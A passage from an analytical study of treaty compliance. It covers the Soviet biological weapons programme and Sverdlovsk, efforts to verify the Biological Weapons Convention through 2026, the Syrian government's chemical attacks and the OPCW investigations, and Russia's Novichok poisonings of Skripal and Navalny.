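Six villages with anthrax in their livestock lay along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres away. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind had blown along this line for most of 2 April and hardly ever again that month. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later. Meselson and colleagues concluded that a cloud of spores had escaped from Compound 19 on 2 April, and that the people had caught anthrax by breathing it in, as the sheep had, rather than from the sheep.

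This is very strong evidence of an accident, but it could not show what the plant had been doing. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. Officials at the facility said that they had been developing a better vaccine, which would have been lawful. In *Biohazard*, Alibek writes instead that the plant was drying anthrax for weapons, and that workers removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machines without it. He heard this from colleagues, and he dates the accident to the Friday before, which does not match the wind direction. He is probably right that the plant was producing anthrax for weapons, given what else is now known about the Soviet programme, but no Western government could have proved it in 1980.

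### Why nobody complained to the Security Council

The Carter and Reagan administrations protested to Moscow about Sverdlovsk six or seven times, according to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente. No party took the matter to the Security Council under Article VI.

The Soviet veto is the obvious reason no complaint was made, but probably not the only one. A complaint would at least have forced Moscow to veto an inquiry in public, which would have been embarrassing if the evidence had been strong. But the evidence was not strong before 1989. The Americans had an unexplained outbreak and suspicious sites, and they could not refute a rival explanation.

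After 1989 Washington and London had much better evidence, but they also had reasons to keep quiet. When they confronted the Soviet government, they said they hoped to settle the matter privately. Leitenberg says they did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was withdrawing from Eastern Europe and agreeing to destroy tens of thousands of tanks. Later they were just as reluctant to weaken Yeltsin. A formal complaint would have risked this cooperation for an investigation that Moscow could block.

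*Russia Biological Overview*, a survey by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention in a 1990 report to Congress and again at the 1991 review conference. However, the United States did not use the convention's own enforcement procedure.

### Pasechnik's defection and Gorbachev's denials

Pasechnik, whose Biopreparat institute was in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. British and American officials questioned him for several months and learned that they had badly underestimated the programme.

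The two governments then delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Leitenberg told Congress this happened in mid-March 1990, but in his slides he dated it 15 May. May is more likely, because the memorandum used to brief Gorbachev on the programme dates from that month, and Leitenberg counted the Western approaches to Soviet leaders from May onwards in his testimony.

The Politburo had been discussing the programme since November 1986, under the heading "Special Problems", because the chemical convention then being negotiated was going to bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites. The leadership decided to destroy the biological stockpiles and the weapon-filling machines within eighteen months, and to keep the rest of the programme. The defence ministry and Biopreparat obtained one extension after another, and the destruction apparently began only in late 1989. Even so, the prospect of inspections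 under the chemical convention had led to a decision to destroy the stockpiles, which the biological convention had failed to bring about in eleven years. It also gave the leadership a reason to get rid of whatever an inspector would most easily recognise and continue the research.

Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the defence industry, sent Gorbachev the three-page memorandum. In it he described the programme, not always truthfully, and added that the Americans had one too. The CISSM slides name only four men who "know everything": Gorbachev, Zaikov, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. Officials with a stake in the programme drafted the reply to the protest. When Alibek took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true".

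American and British leaders and senior officials raised the programme with Gorbachev or his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev first said he did not know and would find out. Later he said there were no such weapons, and that he had heard the Americans had some. In 1991 the two sides began visiting each other's laboratories. The Soviet hosts denied everything, and after touring American sites, the Soviet side accused the United States of continuing offensive work.

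Leitenberg is certain from the Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal and offensive. It is harder to say why Gorbachev did not stop it, since he had overruled the military on missiles and tanks. Leitenberg's best explanation is that Gorbachev faced the question at the worst time. By late 1990 he was relying on the army and the KGB for support, the Baltic republics were leaving the Soviet Union and the cities were short of food. His officials also lied to him habitually, but because he knew the programme existed, their lies can explain only his ignorance of its extent.

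### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Process

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. As president of Russia, he admitted early in 1992, under American pressure, that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. He told the American and British governments privately that Soviet leaders had lied to them. On 11 April he issued a decree ending the programme, and in May a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that the military was responsible for the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

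The men who had run the programme advised Yeltsin to continue it. He promised to dismiss them but never did. He even put one of them, Kuntsevich, in charge of the commission that was to oversee disarmament, and Kuntsevich soon said publicly that he doubted the anthrax had come from the military plant.

That autumn Alibek defected to the United States, and another scientist left Pasechnik's old institute. The United States and Britain said the work was still going on in September 1992. They and Russia then signed a joint statement in Moscow, which began the Trilateral Process. Russia admitted the Soviet violation, said some work had continued until March 1992, and promised access to the defence ministry's biological sites.

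Western teams visited civilian sites between 1992 and 1994, and what they saw confirmed their suspicions, but they never got into the military sites. The agreement was reciprocal, so Russia could inspect American sites on the same terms, and the Russian negotiators used this to stall. They insisted that both sides first settle definitions, procedures and "rules of the road", and they demanded access to the medical research units that the American army and navy run overseas. By 1996 the talks had collapsed, and Yeltsin told President Clinton not to bother him about the subject any more.

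This episode is a problem for the view that equal terms make cooperation easier. Reciprocity looked fair, and Russia might never have signed without it. But only Russia had just admitted to a secret weapons programme, and equal inspection rights let it treat its own violation as a matter of mutual suspicion. Britain had opposed reciprocity from the start. NTI also blames a loss of political momentum as governments turned to other issues. That alone would not explain why the civilian sites opened while the military ones stayed shut. The more likely reason is that the officials who had built the programme still controlled the military sites.

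### What the violation cost

Leitenberg estimates that the Soviet Union cheated successfully for 18 years. The convention had been in force for fourteen and a half years when Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected, and for almost seventeen when Yeltsin admitted the violation. Pasechnik's defection ended the concealment, which neither a lethal accident in a large city nor anything in the treaty had done.

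The penalties were light. Leitenberg's chronology of the Western response contains protests, visits and negotiations, but no sanctions. The big agreements on missiles and conventional forces went ahead while Gorbachev was denying the programme. Afterwards the United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work. The money was well spent, since it opened those facilities to outsiders and very little of their expertise spread. In slides for CISSM, Leitenberg counts ten to twelve specialists who went to Iran, none of them from Biopreparat's four main institutes. But the violator's successor received this aid in the same years that Iraq, which had lost a war and had no veto, had United Nations inspectors on its territory.

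The main consequence for Russia has been a loss of credibility. Russia has never published a full account of the Soviet programme, although one is now requested under the convention's information exchange, and other governments have had little reason to trust its assurances since.

The long denial fits the prediction that a government will hide a breach of a rule that others regard as legitimate, but it is weak evidence for that prediction. Although the veto protected Moscow from the Security Council, exposure threatened the Western trust and credit that Gorbachev needed. That gave him enough reason to lie whether or not he felt any shame about the weapons.

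### Accusations since the Trilateral Process

The defence ministry's three main biological institutes were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014. He was also troubled by a 2012 article by Vladimir Putin that listed "genetic" weapons among those Russia should develop. Putin never clarified the remark. One word in a list of futuristic weapons proves little, but Russia's history gave the government good reason to withdraw it, and it could easily have done so.

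For years American compliance reports said only that Russia's conduct raised doubts. In 2021 the State Department concluded that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of Articles I and II of the convention. Later reports repeated the finding. The published versions give little of the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is. Russia denies having such a programme.

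Russia has made accusations of its own, alleging since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 that laboratories there were working on biological weapons with American funding. The United States and Ukraine say that the laboratories study and contain disease, and that the funding comes from a programme Washington set up after the Soviet collapse to secure dangerous materials. Russia called a consultative meeting of the parties in the summer of 2022, which settled nothing, and then turned to the Security Council under Article VI. That November, only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no state had a veto.

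Moscow's history of false accusations is a reason to doubt these charges. The CISSM slides trace false Soviet claims of American germ warfare back to 1949. The best known concerned the Korean War, and Soviet party documents from 1953 show that Moscow knew those claims were fraudulent. Still, earlier false accusations do not prove that a new one is false, and the convention has no inspectors to investigate it.

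### Attempts to add verification

After the Cold War, the convention's parties tried to restore the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union had cut from the British draft. Government experts studied possible methods from 1991 to 1994. Negotiations on a protocol followed, and ended when the United States rejected it in 2001. Leitenberg finds the rejection hard to forgive because the Soviet Union had deceived the United States about its weapons programme for so long.

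It is uncertain whether inspections under the protocol would have exposed the Soviet programme. The visits of 1992–94 suggest that trained visitors can learn a lot from a site even when their hosts lie to them. But those teams knew where to go and what to look for because defectors had told them. Inspectors without such help might have toured Biopreparat's laboratories and found only civilian work.

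Verification then stayed off the agenda for two decades. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Lucas Fluegel writes that the convention "essentially functions as a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and verification is one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any government can block a result.

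President Trump seemed to change the American position in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". No paper explaining the system followed. Zanders, who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reports in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, presented the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph, and did not connect it with AI. The parties' annual meeting could not begin its work that day because Russia had blocked the agenda.

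The working group met again in February and August 2026. Richard Guthrie, who reports daily on the convention's meetings, records no American plan for AI verification at either session. In February, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the parties agreed that the 2027 review conference should create another working group, on compliance and verification, but disagreed about what it should discuss. The United States wanted verification to cover only the bans on having weapons and the duty to destroy them. Many others wanted it to go further, and some wanted it to include the promise to share technology for peaceful purposes.

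Delegates disagreed again at the August session, according to Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). American delegates questioned the phrase "legally-binding". India asked that any verification apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". Russia pressed its proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad, much the same target its negotiators chose in the 1990s. Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, and says the vast majority broadly supported the draft. By the end of the week delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, but these agreements lapse if the whole report fails. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists export controls among the issues that remained deeply contested.

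The last session opened on 7 December 2026, giving delegates five days to finish. Secretary-General António Guterres reminded them in a video message that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If they succeed, the 2027 review conference can set up a group to start discussing verification.

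## Syria's chemical attacks after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention

Unlike the biological convention, the chemical convention has inspectors, but Syria broke it almost from the day it joined. Bashar al-Assad's government gave the inspectors a false declaration, kept part of its arsenal, and dropped sarin and chlorine on rebel-held towns during the civil war. Official investigators have blamed the government for ten chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018, all of which it denied.

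### How Syria came to join

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area of suburbs and farmland outside Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from more than 1,000 to more than 1,400. A United Nations team collected "clear and convincing evidence" of the sarin (cited in OPCW, 2023), but it had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. The government blamed the rebels. Syria had not yet joined the convention, so the attack does not count as a Syrian violation of it.

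The United States threatened air strikes. Before carrying them out, it agreed with Russia, Assad's ally, on a plan for Syria to join the convention, declare its whole chemical weapons stockpile and let an international operation remove it. Syria accepted the plan in September 2013 under pressure from both powers and to avert the strikes, according to AFP's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria* (2026).

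The Security Council made the plan binding on 27 September in Resolution 2118. The resolution also required Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site or person that the OPCW had grounds to believe was important. Syria therefore joined on harsher terms than any other party to a convention that otherwise sets the same rules for all its members. The Council warned of further measures if Syria cheated, but those would need another resolution, which Russia could veto.

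Syria had stayed outside the convention for twenty years. *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, attributes the absence of Syria, Egypt and Israel to regional tensions and unresolved arms control concerns. Syria's main concern was Israel's nuclear arsenal, which it could not match and which its chemical weapons were supposed to offset. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it has broken no commitment by having nuclear weapons. Syria's complaint was about fairness, though not about the convention's text, because the same ban on chemical weapons would have removed Syria's deterrent but not Israel's.

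The complaint may have been sincere, but it did not stop Assad from giving up most of his stockpile in 2013 and getting nothing from Israel in return. His government might not survive the year, and it had more urgent worries than the regional balance, including American bombing.

Syria is a difficult test of Franck's theory, in which a rule's legitimacy rests partly on consent, because Syria formally consented under threat from American warships. A defender of the theory can fairly argue that Assad never accepted the rule, so his breaking it doesn't show how states treat rules they do accept.

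That reply is mostly right, but it leaves few states on which to test the theory. If coerced members do not count against it, then members that never wanted the weapons should not count in its favour. Syria does count against the popular belief that states obey equal rules because the rules are equal, since that belief does not depend on how a state came to join.

### What Syria declared and what it kept

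Syria told the OPCW that it had chemical weapons at 26 locations, the Associated Press (2026) reports. The international operation removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents, according to *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026), and the OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared. The American threat succeeded in eliminating most of a large arsenal in the middle of a war, and the United States did not have to use force.

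The Chemical Weapons Convention could not rid Syria of chlorine, because the treaty's general purpose criterion allows the chemical for peaceful uses. Syria had no duty to declare or destroy its ordinary industrial supply, and the government could keep buying chlorine cylinders. Turning a cylinder into a bomb took little more than a metal frame and a helicopter.

The operation also missed what Syria had hidden. From 2014, an OPCW team questioned Syria's declaration and opened 24 separate issues. Seventeen remained unresolved while Assad was still in power, according to CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*. Fighting kept inspectors away from many places. Cameras with GPS could replace them at some declared sites, but Gregory Koblentz, a chemical and biological weapons specialist quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said that for undeclared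 sites "you really need inspectors on the ground".

Observers could no longer put the gaps in Syria's declaration down to lost papers and the chaos of war once Assad had fallen and inspectors could visit suspected sites, read documents and interview people who had worked in the programme. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), the OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, told the parties that Syria had deliberately left out many important elements and that the old government had tried to mislead the OPCW "continuously but unsuccessfully". "Unsuccessfully" is a little generous to his organisation, because its staff knew that the declaration was wrong but did not know where the missing weapons were, and Syria went on to use sarin.

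### The attacks

At first the OPCW could say whether a chemical attack had taken place but not who was behind it, because its Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to assign responsibility. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's agreement, set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify the perpetrators.

The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2016), as the Council called it, blamed Syrian helicopters for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015. The earliest was in April 2014, when ships were still carrying the declared stockpile away. It also blamed Islamic State for an attack with mustard gas, so it did not exist only to accuse Damascus. By the end of 2016 it had attributed three chlorine attacks to the government. The later attacks that official investigators have attributed to it are these:

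| Date | Place | Agent | People harmed | Who attributed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2016 | Kafr Zeita | Chlorine | 35 injured | OPCW team, 2026 |
| 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Sarin, chlorine, sarin | At least 106 affected | OPCW team, 2020 |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | More than 80 killed | Joint investigation, 2017 |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | 12 affected | OPCW team, 2021 |
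| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | 43 killed | OPCW team, 2023 |

These are only the cases in which investigators reached a conclusion. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, cites reports of more than 300 chemical attacks by the government. Nobody has examined most of those to the same standard, and the true number must lie between the two counts.

Chemical evidence implicated the government in the Khan Shaykhun attack. The joint investigators found that the sarin had most likely been made from a precursor in Syria's original stockpile, which the government had supposedly given up.

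Chlorine has no such signature, since anyone can buy it, so the OPCW's investigators at Douma, the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, had to work out how the gas had arrived. Two yellow cylinders had landed on apartment buildings on the evening of 7 April 2018. One burst on a roof, and its gas killed 43 people in the building below. The other broke through a ceiling and came to rest on a bed in an empty flat, where it leaked slowly.

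The investigators first established that the cylinders had released the gas. They reviewed data from 70 samples and found compounds that form when concentrated chlorine meets certain materials, including conifer wood. Levels of these compounds fell with distance from the cylinders. Both cylinders sat in wheeled metal cradles suited to rolling them out of an aircraft's hold. Experts ran almost 80,000 simulated falls and concluded that a helicopter had dropped both cylinders.

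The investigators then tried to identify the helicopter used in the Douma attack. Fourteen witnesses placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:38. Flight observers had recorded five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase between 19:00 and 19:23, and five circling over Douma during the period the witnesses gave. The flight from Dumayr to Douma takes 8 to 15 minutes. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace, and the investigators had no conclusive evidence that anyone but Syria flew those helicopters. A squadron at Dumayr answered to the commander of the Tiger Forces, the elite unit leading the assault on Douma.

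This is a strong circumstantial case against the Syrian air force, but a weaker one against any particular officer. Two sources told the investigators that officers at Dumayr had discussed using chlorine that evening. The OPCW mentions this but did not rely on it, because the investigators could not confirm it well enough. They also could not trace the orders. They used a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court would require.

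The most recent case, Kafr Zeita, is the first in which Syria helped the investigators. The OPCW (2026) found that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital. Assad's government had ignored the investigators' questions, but its successor gave them documents. The new government has an obvious interest in blaming the old one, but it did not supply the main physical evidence, the cylinder, which the OPCW had held since April 2017.

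### The claim that rebels staged the attacks

Syria and Russia said that rebels and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service, had staged the Douma attack with Western help. In different versions of this claim, the rescuers had filmed actors, brought in bodies from elsewhere, splashed household bleach at the scene, or carried the cylinders up to holes made by ordinary shells.

The evidence is inconsistent with the theory that rebels staged the attack, although they had a plausible motive, since they stood to gain if Western governments bombed Assad. Bleach would not have left the pattern of compounds that the laboratories found. A forger would have had to reproduce that pattern in two buildings without knowing where inspectors would take samples, and before scientists had published the relevant findings on chlorine and conifer wood. The bodies showed no wounds, and their stiffness indicated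 that the victims had died within about 9 to 16 hours of the bodies' removal early the next morning.

The investigators calculated that the cylinder on the bed had fallen from about 1,000 metres or less, but Russia's more technical objection was that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns to avoid ground fire. The investigators replied that the helicopters flew after sunset and that a missile system the rebels had once captured was no longer in use. This reply is reasonable but relies more on judgement than on measurement. Flight records might have settled the point, but neither Syria nor Russia provided any.

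Doubts also came from two former OPCW employees, who leaked material that questioned the Fact-Finding Mission's earlier work on Douma (Bangkok Post, 2023). The leaks damaged confidence in the organisation. For the 2023 attribution report, however, investigators brought in ballistics and trajectory experts who had never worked on the case. These experts concluded that the cylinders could not have been placed by hand, given the damage to them.

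Syria could have helped investigators test its account, but it refused them access to Douma. It had promised to keep the two cylinders secure for its own inquiry, but in July 2021 it reported that they no longer existed. It never shared any results from that inquiry. Russia would not supply evidence because it considered the investigation illegal.

### Votes, vetoes and air strikes

The joint investigation reported on Khan Shaykhun in October 2017 and ended within weeks, after Russia attacked its methods and vetoed the renewal of its mandate. According to Arms Control Today's *Collateral Damage?*, this left it largely to national governments to determine who was responsible, and Syria and Russia could easily dismiss their intelligence agencies.

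Reports of chemical attacks then rose sharply in early 2018. Analysts the OPCW consulted thought the end of the joint investigation might have contributed. The timing fits, but the government was also starting its final offensive in eastern Ghouta, which would have led to more attacks of every kind.

In June 2018 the convention's parties voted at a special session to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. This bypassed the veto in the UN Security Council, because each party to the convention has one vote and none can block a decision alone. Russia maintained that the parties had exceeded their powers under the convention. The OPCW's new Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later and wrote the reports on Ltamenah, Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita. The team supplies facts, and the parties decide what to do with them. It cannot convict anyone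 or formally declare that a state has broken the convention.

After the OPCW's first report attributing chemical attacks to Syria, its Executive Council set out in July 2020 what Syria had to do, including declaring the weapons it still had. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the parties suspended its voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member. The loss mattered little to Assad, who was already deceiving the organisation. So the OPCW could attribute attacks to a state under Russia's protection and penalise it, provided the penalty was small.

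Heavier penalties had to come from outside the convention. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. On 14 April 2018, a week after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France struck a research centre near Damascus and a military site near Homs. The Security Council had not authorised either operation.

The strikes seem to have deterred Assad only partly. The 2017 strike did not prevent the attacks on Saraqib and Douma, but investigators have attributed no sarin attack after that strike to the government, only chlorine attacks, and no attack of any kind after Douma. Perhaps Assad concluded that sarin would provoke American missile strikes and that chlorine usually would not. He may also have been short of sarin, and after 2018 he had fewer towns left to retake. The OPCW was still examining more than 16 other reported incidents in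 November 2025, so investigators may yet attribute more attacks.

### What the attacks gained and what they cost

Syria and Russia argued that Assad had no reason to use chemical weapons because they would have been militarily and politically futile. Many opponents of the weapons agree with the military part of this argument. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) refers to a general belief that they have little military utility. That may be true against trained troops with masks and suits, but the people of Douma had no such protection.

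Talks on the surrender of Douma broke down on 6 April 2018, and the bombing resumed. A gas attack followed the next evening. On the morning of 8 April, the rebel group Jaysh al-Islam agreed to give up the town and leave for the north. People with inside knowledge of the talks told the investigators that the pressure on civilians after the gas attack played a key part in that decision, together with a threat of heavier shelling.

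The lack of any safe shelter in Douma helps explain that pressure. Civilians hid from bombs in basements, but chlorine is heavier than air and sinks. Residents had learned to climb to higher floors during a chemical attack, but some of the 43 died doing this because the cylinder was on the roof.

The government would almost certainly have taken Douma without chlorine, because it had besieged the area for five years and the neighbouring areas had already surrendered. The gas probably saved Assad some days or weeks of street fighting. This is a much smaller gain than staying in power, the reason usually given for his use of chemical weapons. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, describes that use as part of a "desperate and bloody bid to stay in power".

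Desperation is a more plausible motive for the attack on Kafr Zeita. In the autumn of 2016 rebels were advancing on Hama, where the air force had its main base for the region, and the helicopter dropped its cylinder during the operation to stop them. By 2018 the government was winning, and the investigators had information that the high command had by then delegated the use of chlorine to field commanders. This suggests that chlorine had become a routine weapon rather than a last resort.

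Assad lost little by the later attacks. Ghouta led to the loss of his entire declared arsenal, if his forces fired the rockets, but the later attacks led only to damage at some military sites and the loss of Syria's vote at the OPCW in The Hague. CSIS noted, before his fall, that he had won back most of Syria and returned to the Arab League. Some American policymakers went further and said that the 2013 deal had protected him, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. That view has some merit for the first year, when the removal operation needed his government's cooperation. It explains less about later years, when Russian forces were in the country and American leaders had little desire for another war.

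Throughout, the Syrian government condemned the use of chemical weapons "by anyone, anywhere, at any time". Syria hid its breach, as Franck would expect of a state that breaks a rule others respect. But a simpler reason to lie was that denial made another American missile strike harder to justify. Russia could protect Syria from the Security Council but had not protected it from American missiles.

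### After Assad

Assad's chemical weapons did not save him, and he fled on 8 December 2024 as rebels closed in on Damascus. The penalties for using those weapons had not brought him down. The new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa invited the OPCW in, and in February 2025 a member of the OPCW's attribution team entered Syria for the first time.

The search has been slow. After the collapse, Israel bombed suspected chemical sites to keep their contents from falling into the wrong hands, which also destroyed evidence. In March 2026, inspectors had to leave for a time because of the American and Israeli war with Iran. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts his country will ever manage a completely accurate declaration.

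In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In June the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta in 2013. The match does not prove who fired the rockets at Ghouta, but the old government's secret stock of them makes its account of the attack harder to believe.

The parties restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026. In 2021 they had required Syria to first complete the measures it had refused to take. It had not done so, but the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances". The decision was sensible, since the new government was cooperating and Assad had been responsible for the deception. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions they had seen destroyed since 2014. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon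 materials* (2026) reports that Russia, which had denied for years that Assad used such weapons, commended the progress.

Punishing individuals is proving harder. The United States lifted its sanctions on Assad's chemical weapons scientists in June 2025, while restoring relations with Damascus (Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep, 2026, *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad’s Chemical Weapons Scientists?*). Syria is moving towards trials. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, urges its prosecutors to bring chemical weapons charges only where they can tie a detainee to a specific attack. The OPCW's findings are about units and airbases, so they will not always provide that link.

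Money is now the more immediate problem. In March 2026 an American diplomat told the Security Council that the United States was proud to be helping with the destruction, and asked other countries to contribute. By October, Koblentz writes, the United States had halted its own funding. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November the OPCW was short of a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December, and the work in Syria may have to stop.

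Other governments have offered much less help. Germany gave €1.4 million for the Syrian mission in November (Hadawe, 2026, *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*), and Britain had given €585,000 in September. The OPCW's budget is still short by about €21 million, and its inspectors have a list of some 100 suspected sites that Assad never declared.

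## Russia's nerve agents and the poisonings of Skripal and Navalny

Russia joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in November 1997 with one of the two largest chemical arsenals in the world, and spent most of the next twenty years destroying it under inspection. In September 2017 it finished destroying the 39,967 tonnes it had declared, and the OPCW (2017) congratulated it on "a major milestone". Less than six months later, someone contaminated a door handle in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared.

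### The Novichok agents

Soviet chemists developed the Novichoks, or "newcomers", in a secret programme that began in the 1970s. Like sarin, they block enzymes that control nerve signals, and a tiny amount on the skin can kill. Outsiders learned of them after the Soviet collapse, when several scientists, including the analytical chemist Vil Mirzayanov, said publicly that the work had continued.

Russia left the Novichoks out of its declaration and later denied ever developing them. It was required to declare them even though none was on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals in 1997, because the general purpose criterion also covers unlisted chemicals.

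The same criterion makes the gap in the declaration harder to prove. A state may keep small amounts of a nerve agent to test protective equipment and treatments, so a few grams in a Russian laboratory could have been lawful. Britain's national security adviser told NATO in April 2018 that intelligence showed Russia had gone further, producing and stockpiling small quantities in the 2000s. Lord Hughes, a former Supreme Court judge who led the British public inquiry into the Salisbury poisonings, accepted this in *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (2025). He was "sure" that Russia had Novichoks in 1997 and still had them in 2018, and he used that word only for findings that met the criminal standard of proof. He heard some of the evidence in secret, so outsiders can assess the scientists' accounts but not the intelligence.

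### Salisbury and the death of Dawn Sturgess

Sergei Skripal, a former officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was convicted of treason by a Russian court. Russia pardoned him in 2010 and let him go to Britain in a prisoner exchange. He was living in Salisbury under his own name when he and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the city centre on 4 March 2018. Both survived, as did a police officer who was poisoned at their house.

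The British defence laboratory at Porton Down identified a Novichok in samples from the patients. At Britain's request, an OPCW team collected its own samples in Salisbury, and laboratories in other countries found the same agent in them, almost free of impurities. The British government, not the OPCW, named Russia as the attacker.

On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Charlie Rowley gave his partner, Dawn Sturgess, what looked like a bottle of Nina Ricci perfume. She put some on her wrists, fell ill almost at once and died on 8 July. The bottle held Novichok that was 97 to 98 per cent pure. OPCW laboratories confirmed it was the same type as in Salisbury, and British tests later showed it very probably came from the same batch. Hughes thinks Rowley found the bottle within days of the March attack and kept it unopened for months.

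Hughes found that three members of GRU Unit 29155 had come to London under the names Petrov, Boshirov and Fedotov to kill Skripal. Petrov and Boshirov went to Salisbury on two successive days and walked to the area around Skripal's house four times. Investigators found traces of Novichok in their London hotel room. The two men did not return there after the attack, so they must have had the poison before it was put on Skripal's door. This is much better evidence against Russia than the purity of the agent, which suggests that a state laboratory made it but does not identify the state.

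The evidence about who gave the order is less direct. Hughes was sure that someone at a very high level had authorised the attack. He concluded that President Putin must have approved it, reasoning that power in Russia is concentrated in the president and that officials would not risk an assassination abroad without his approval. That is probably right, but Hughes inferred it from how the Russian state works, and he does not cite an order in the public part of his report.

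Russia took no part in the inquiry. Its embassy had called the affair "a blatant provocation by the British authorities", and Petrov and Boshirov told Russian television that they were tourists and that snow had spoiled their sightseeing. But they had walked away from the sights and into a housing estate. The foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that one of the OPCW's laboratories had found a chemical that does not occur in Russian nerve agents, but the chemical was a tracer that the OPCW adds to the samples it sends out.

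Hughes granted some of the Russian points. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, had accused Putin of threatening traitors with death in 2010, but Putin had actually said then that Russia's services did not use such methods. Hughes also assumed, for the sake of argument, that Britain had its own Novichok. But to stage the attack, British officials would have had to discover on the Saturday morning that two Russians were taking a train to Salisbury, and pick Skripal as the victim that day. They would then have had to rely on the two men to come back on Sunday and walk past his neighbourhood again.

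### The two Navalny cases

Alexei Navalny, the most prominent opponent of Putin's government, fell into a coma on a flight from Siberia in August 2020. The plane landed at Omsk, and his family and supporters had him moved to a hospital in Berlin. A German military laboratory found a Novichok in his samples. The OPCW's designated laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed that his enzymes showed the typical effect of a nerve agent. They also confirmed traces of a chemical that was not on the convention's lists, even though the parties had added Novichoks to those lists only months before.

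The United States blamed Russian agents, arguing that no other country had developed and used these chemicals. Two UN human rights investigators also held Russia responsible. The European Court of Human Rights ruled only that Russia had failed to investigate properly, and Hughes made no finding on the case. Russia replied that doctors in Omsk had found no poison and that other governments would not let it examine the samples. It offers no explanation for Navalny's coma. Russia did ask the OPCW to send a team, but the OPCW's head, quoted in Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons*, said the visit never took place because of conditions Moscow set.

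Navalny recovered, but died in a Russian prison on 16 February 2024. Russia said he died of natural causes. Two years later Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine, a poison from South American frogs, in samples from his body. Their *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) accuses Russia of breaking both conventions, because epibatidine is a toxin as well as a toxic chemical. The five governments also said they were concerned that Russia had not destroyed all its chemical weapons.

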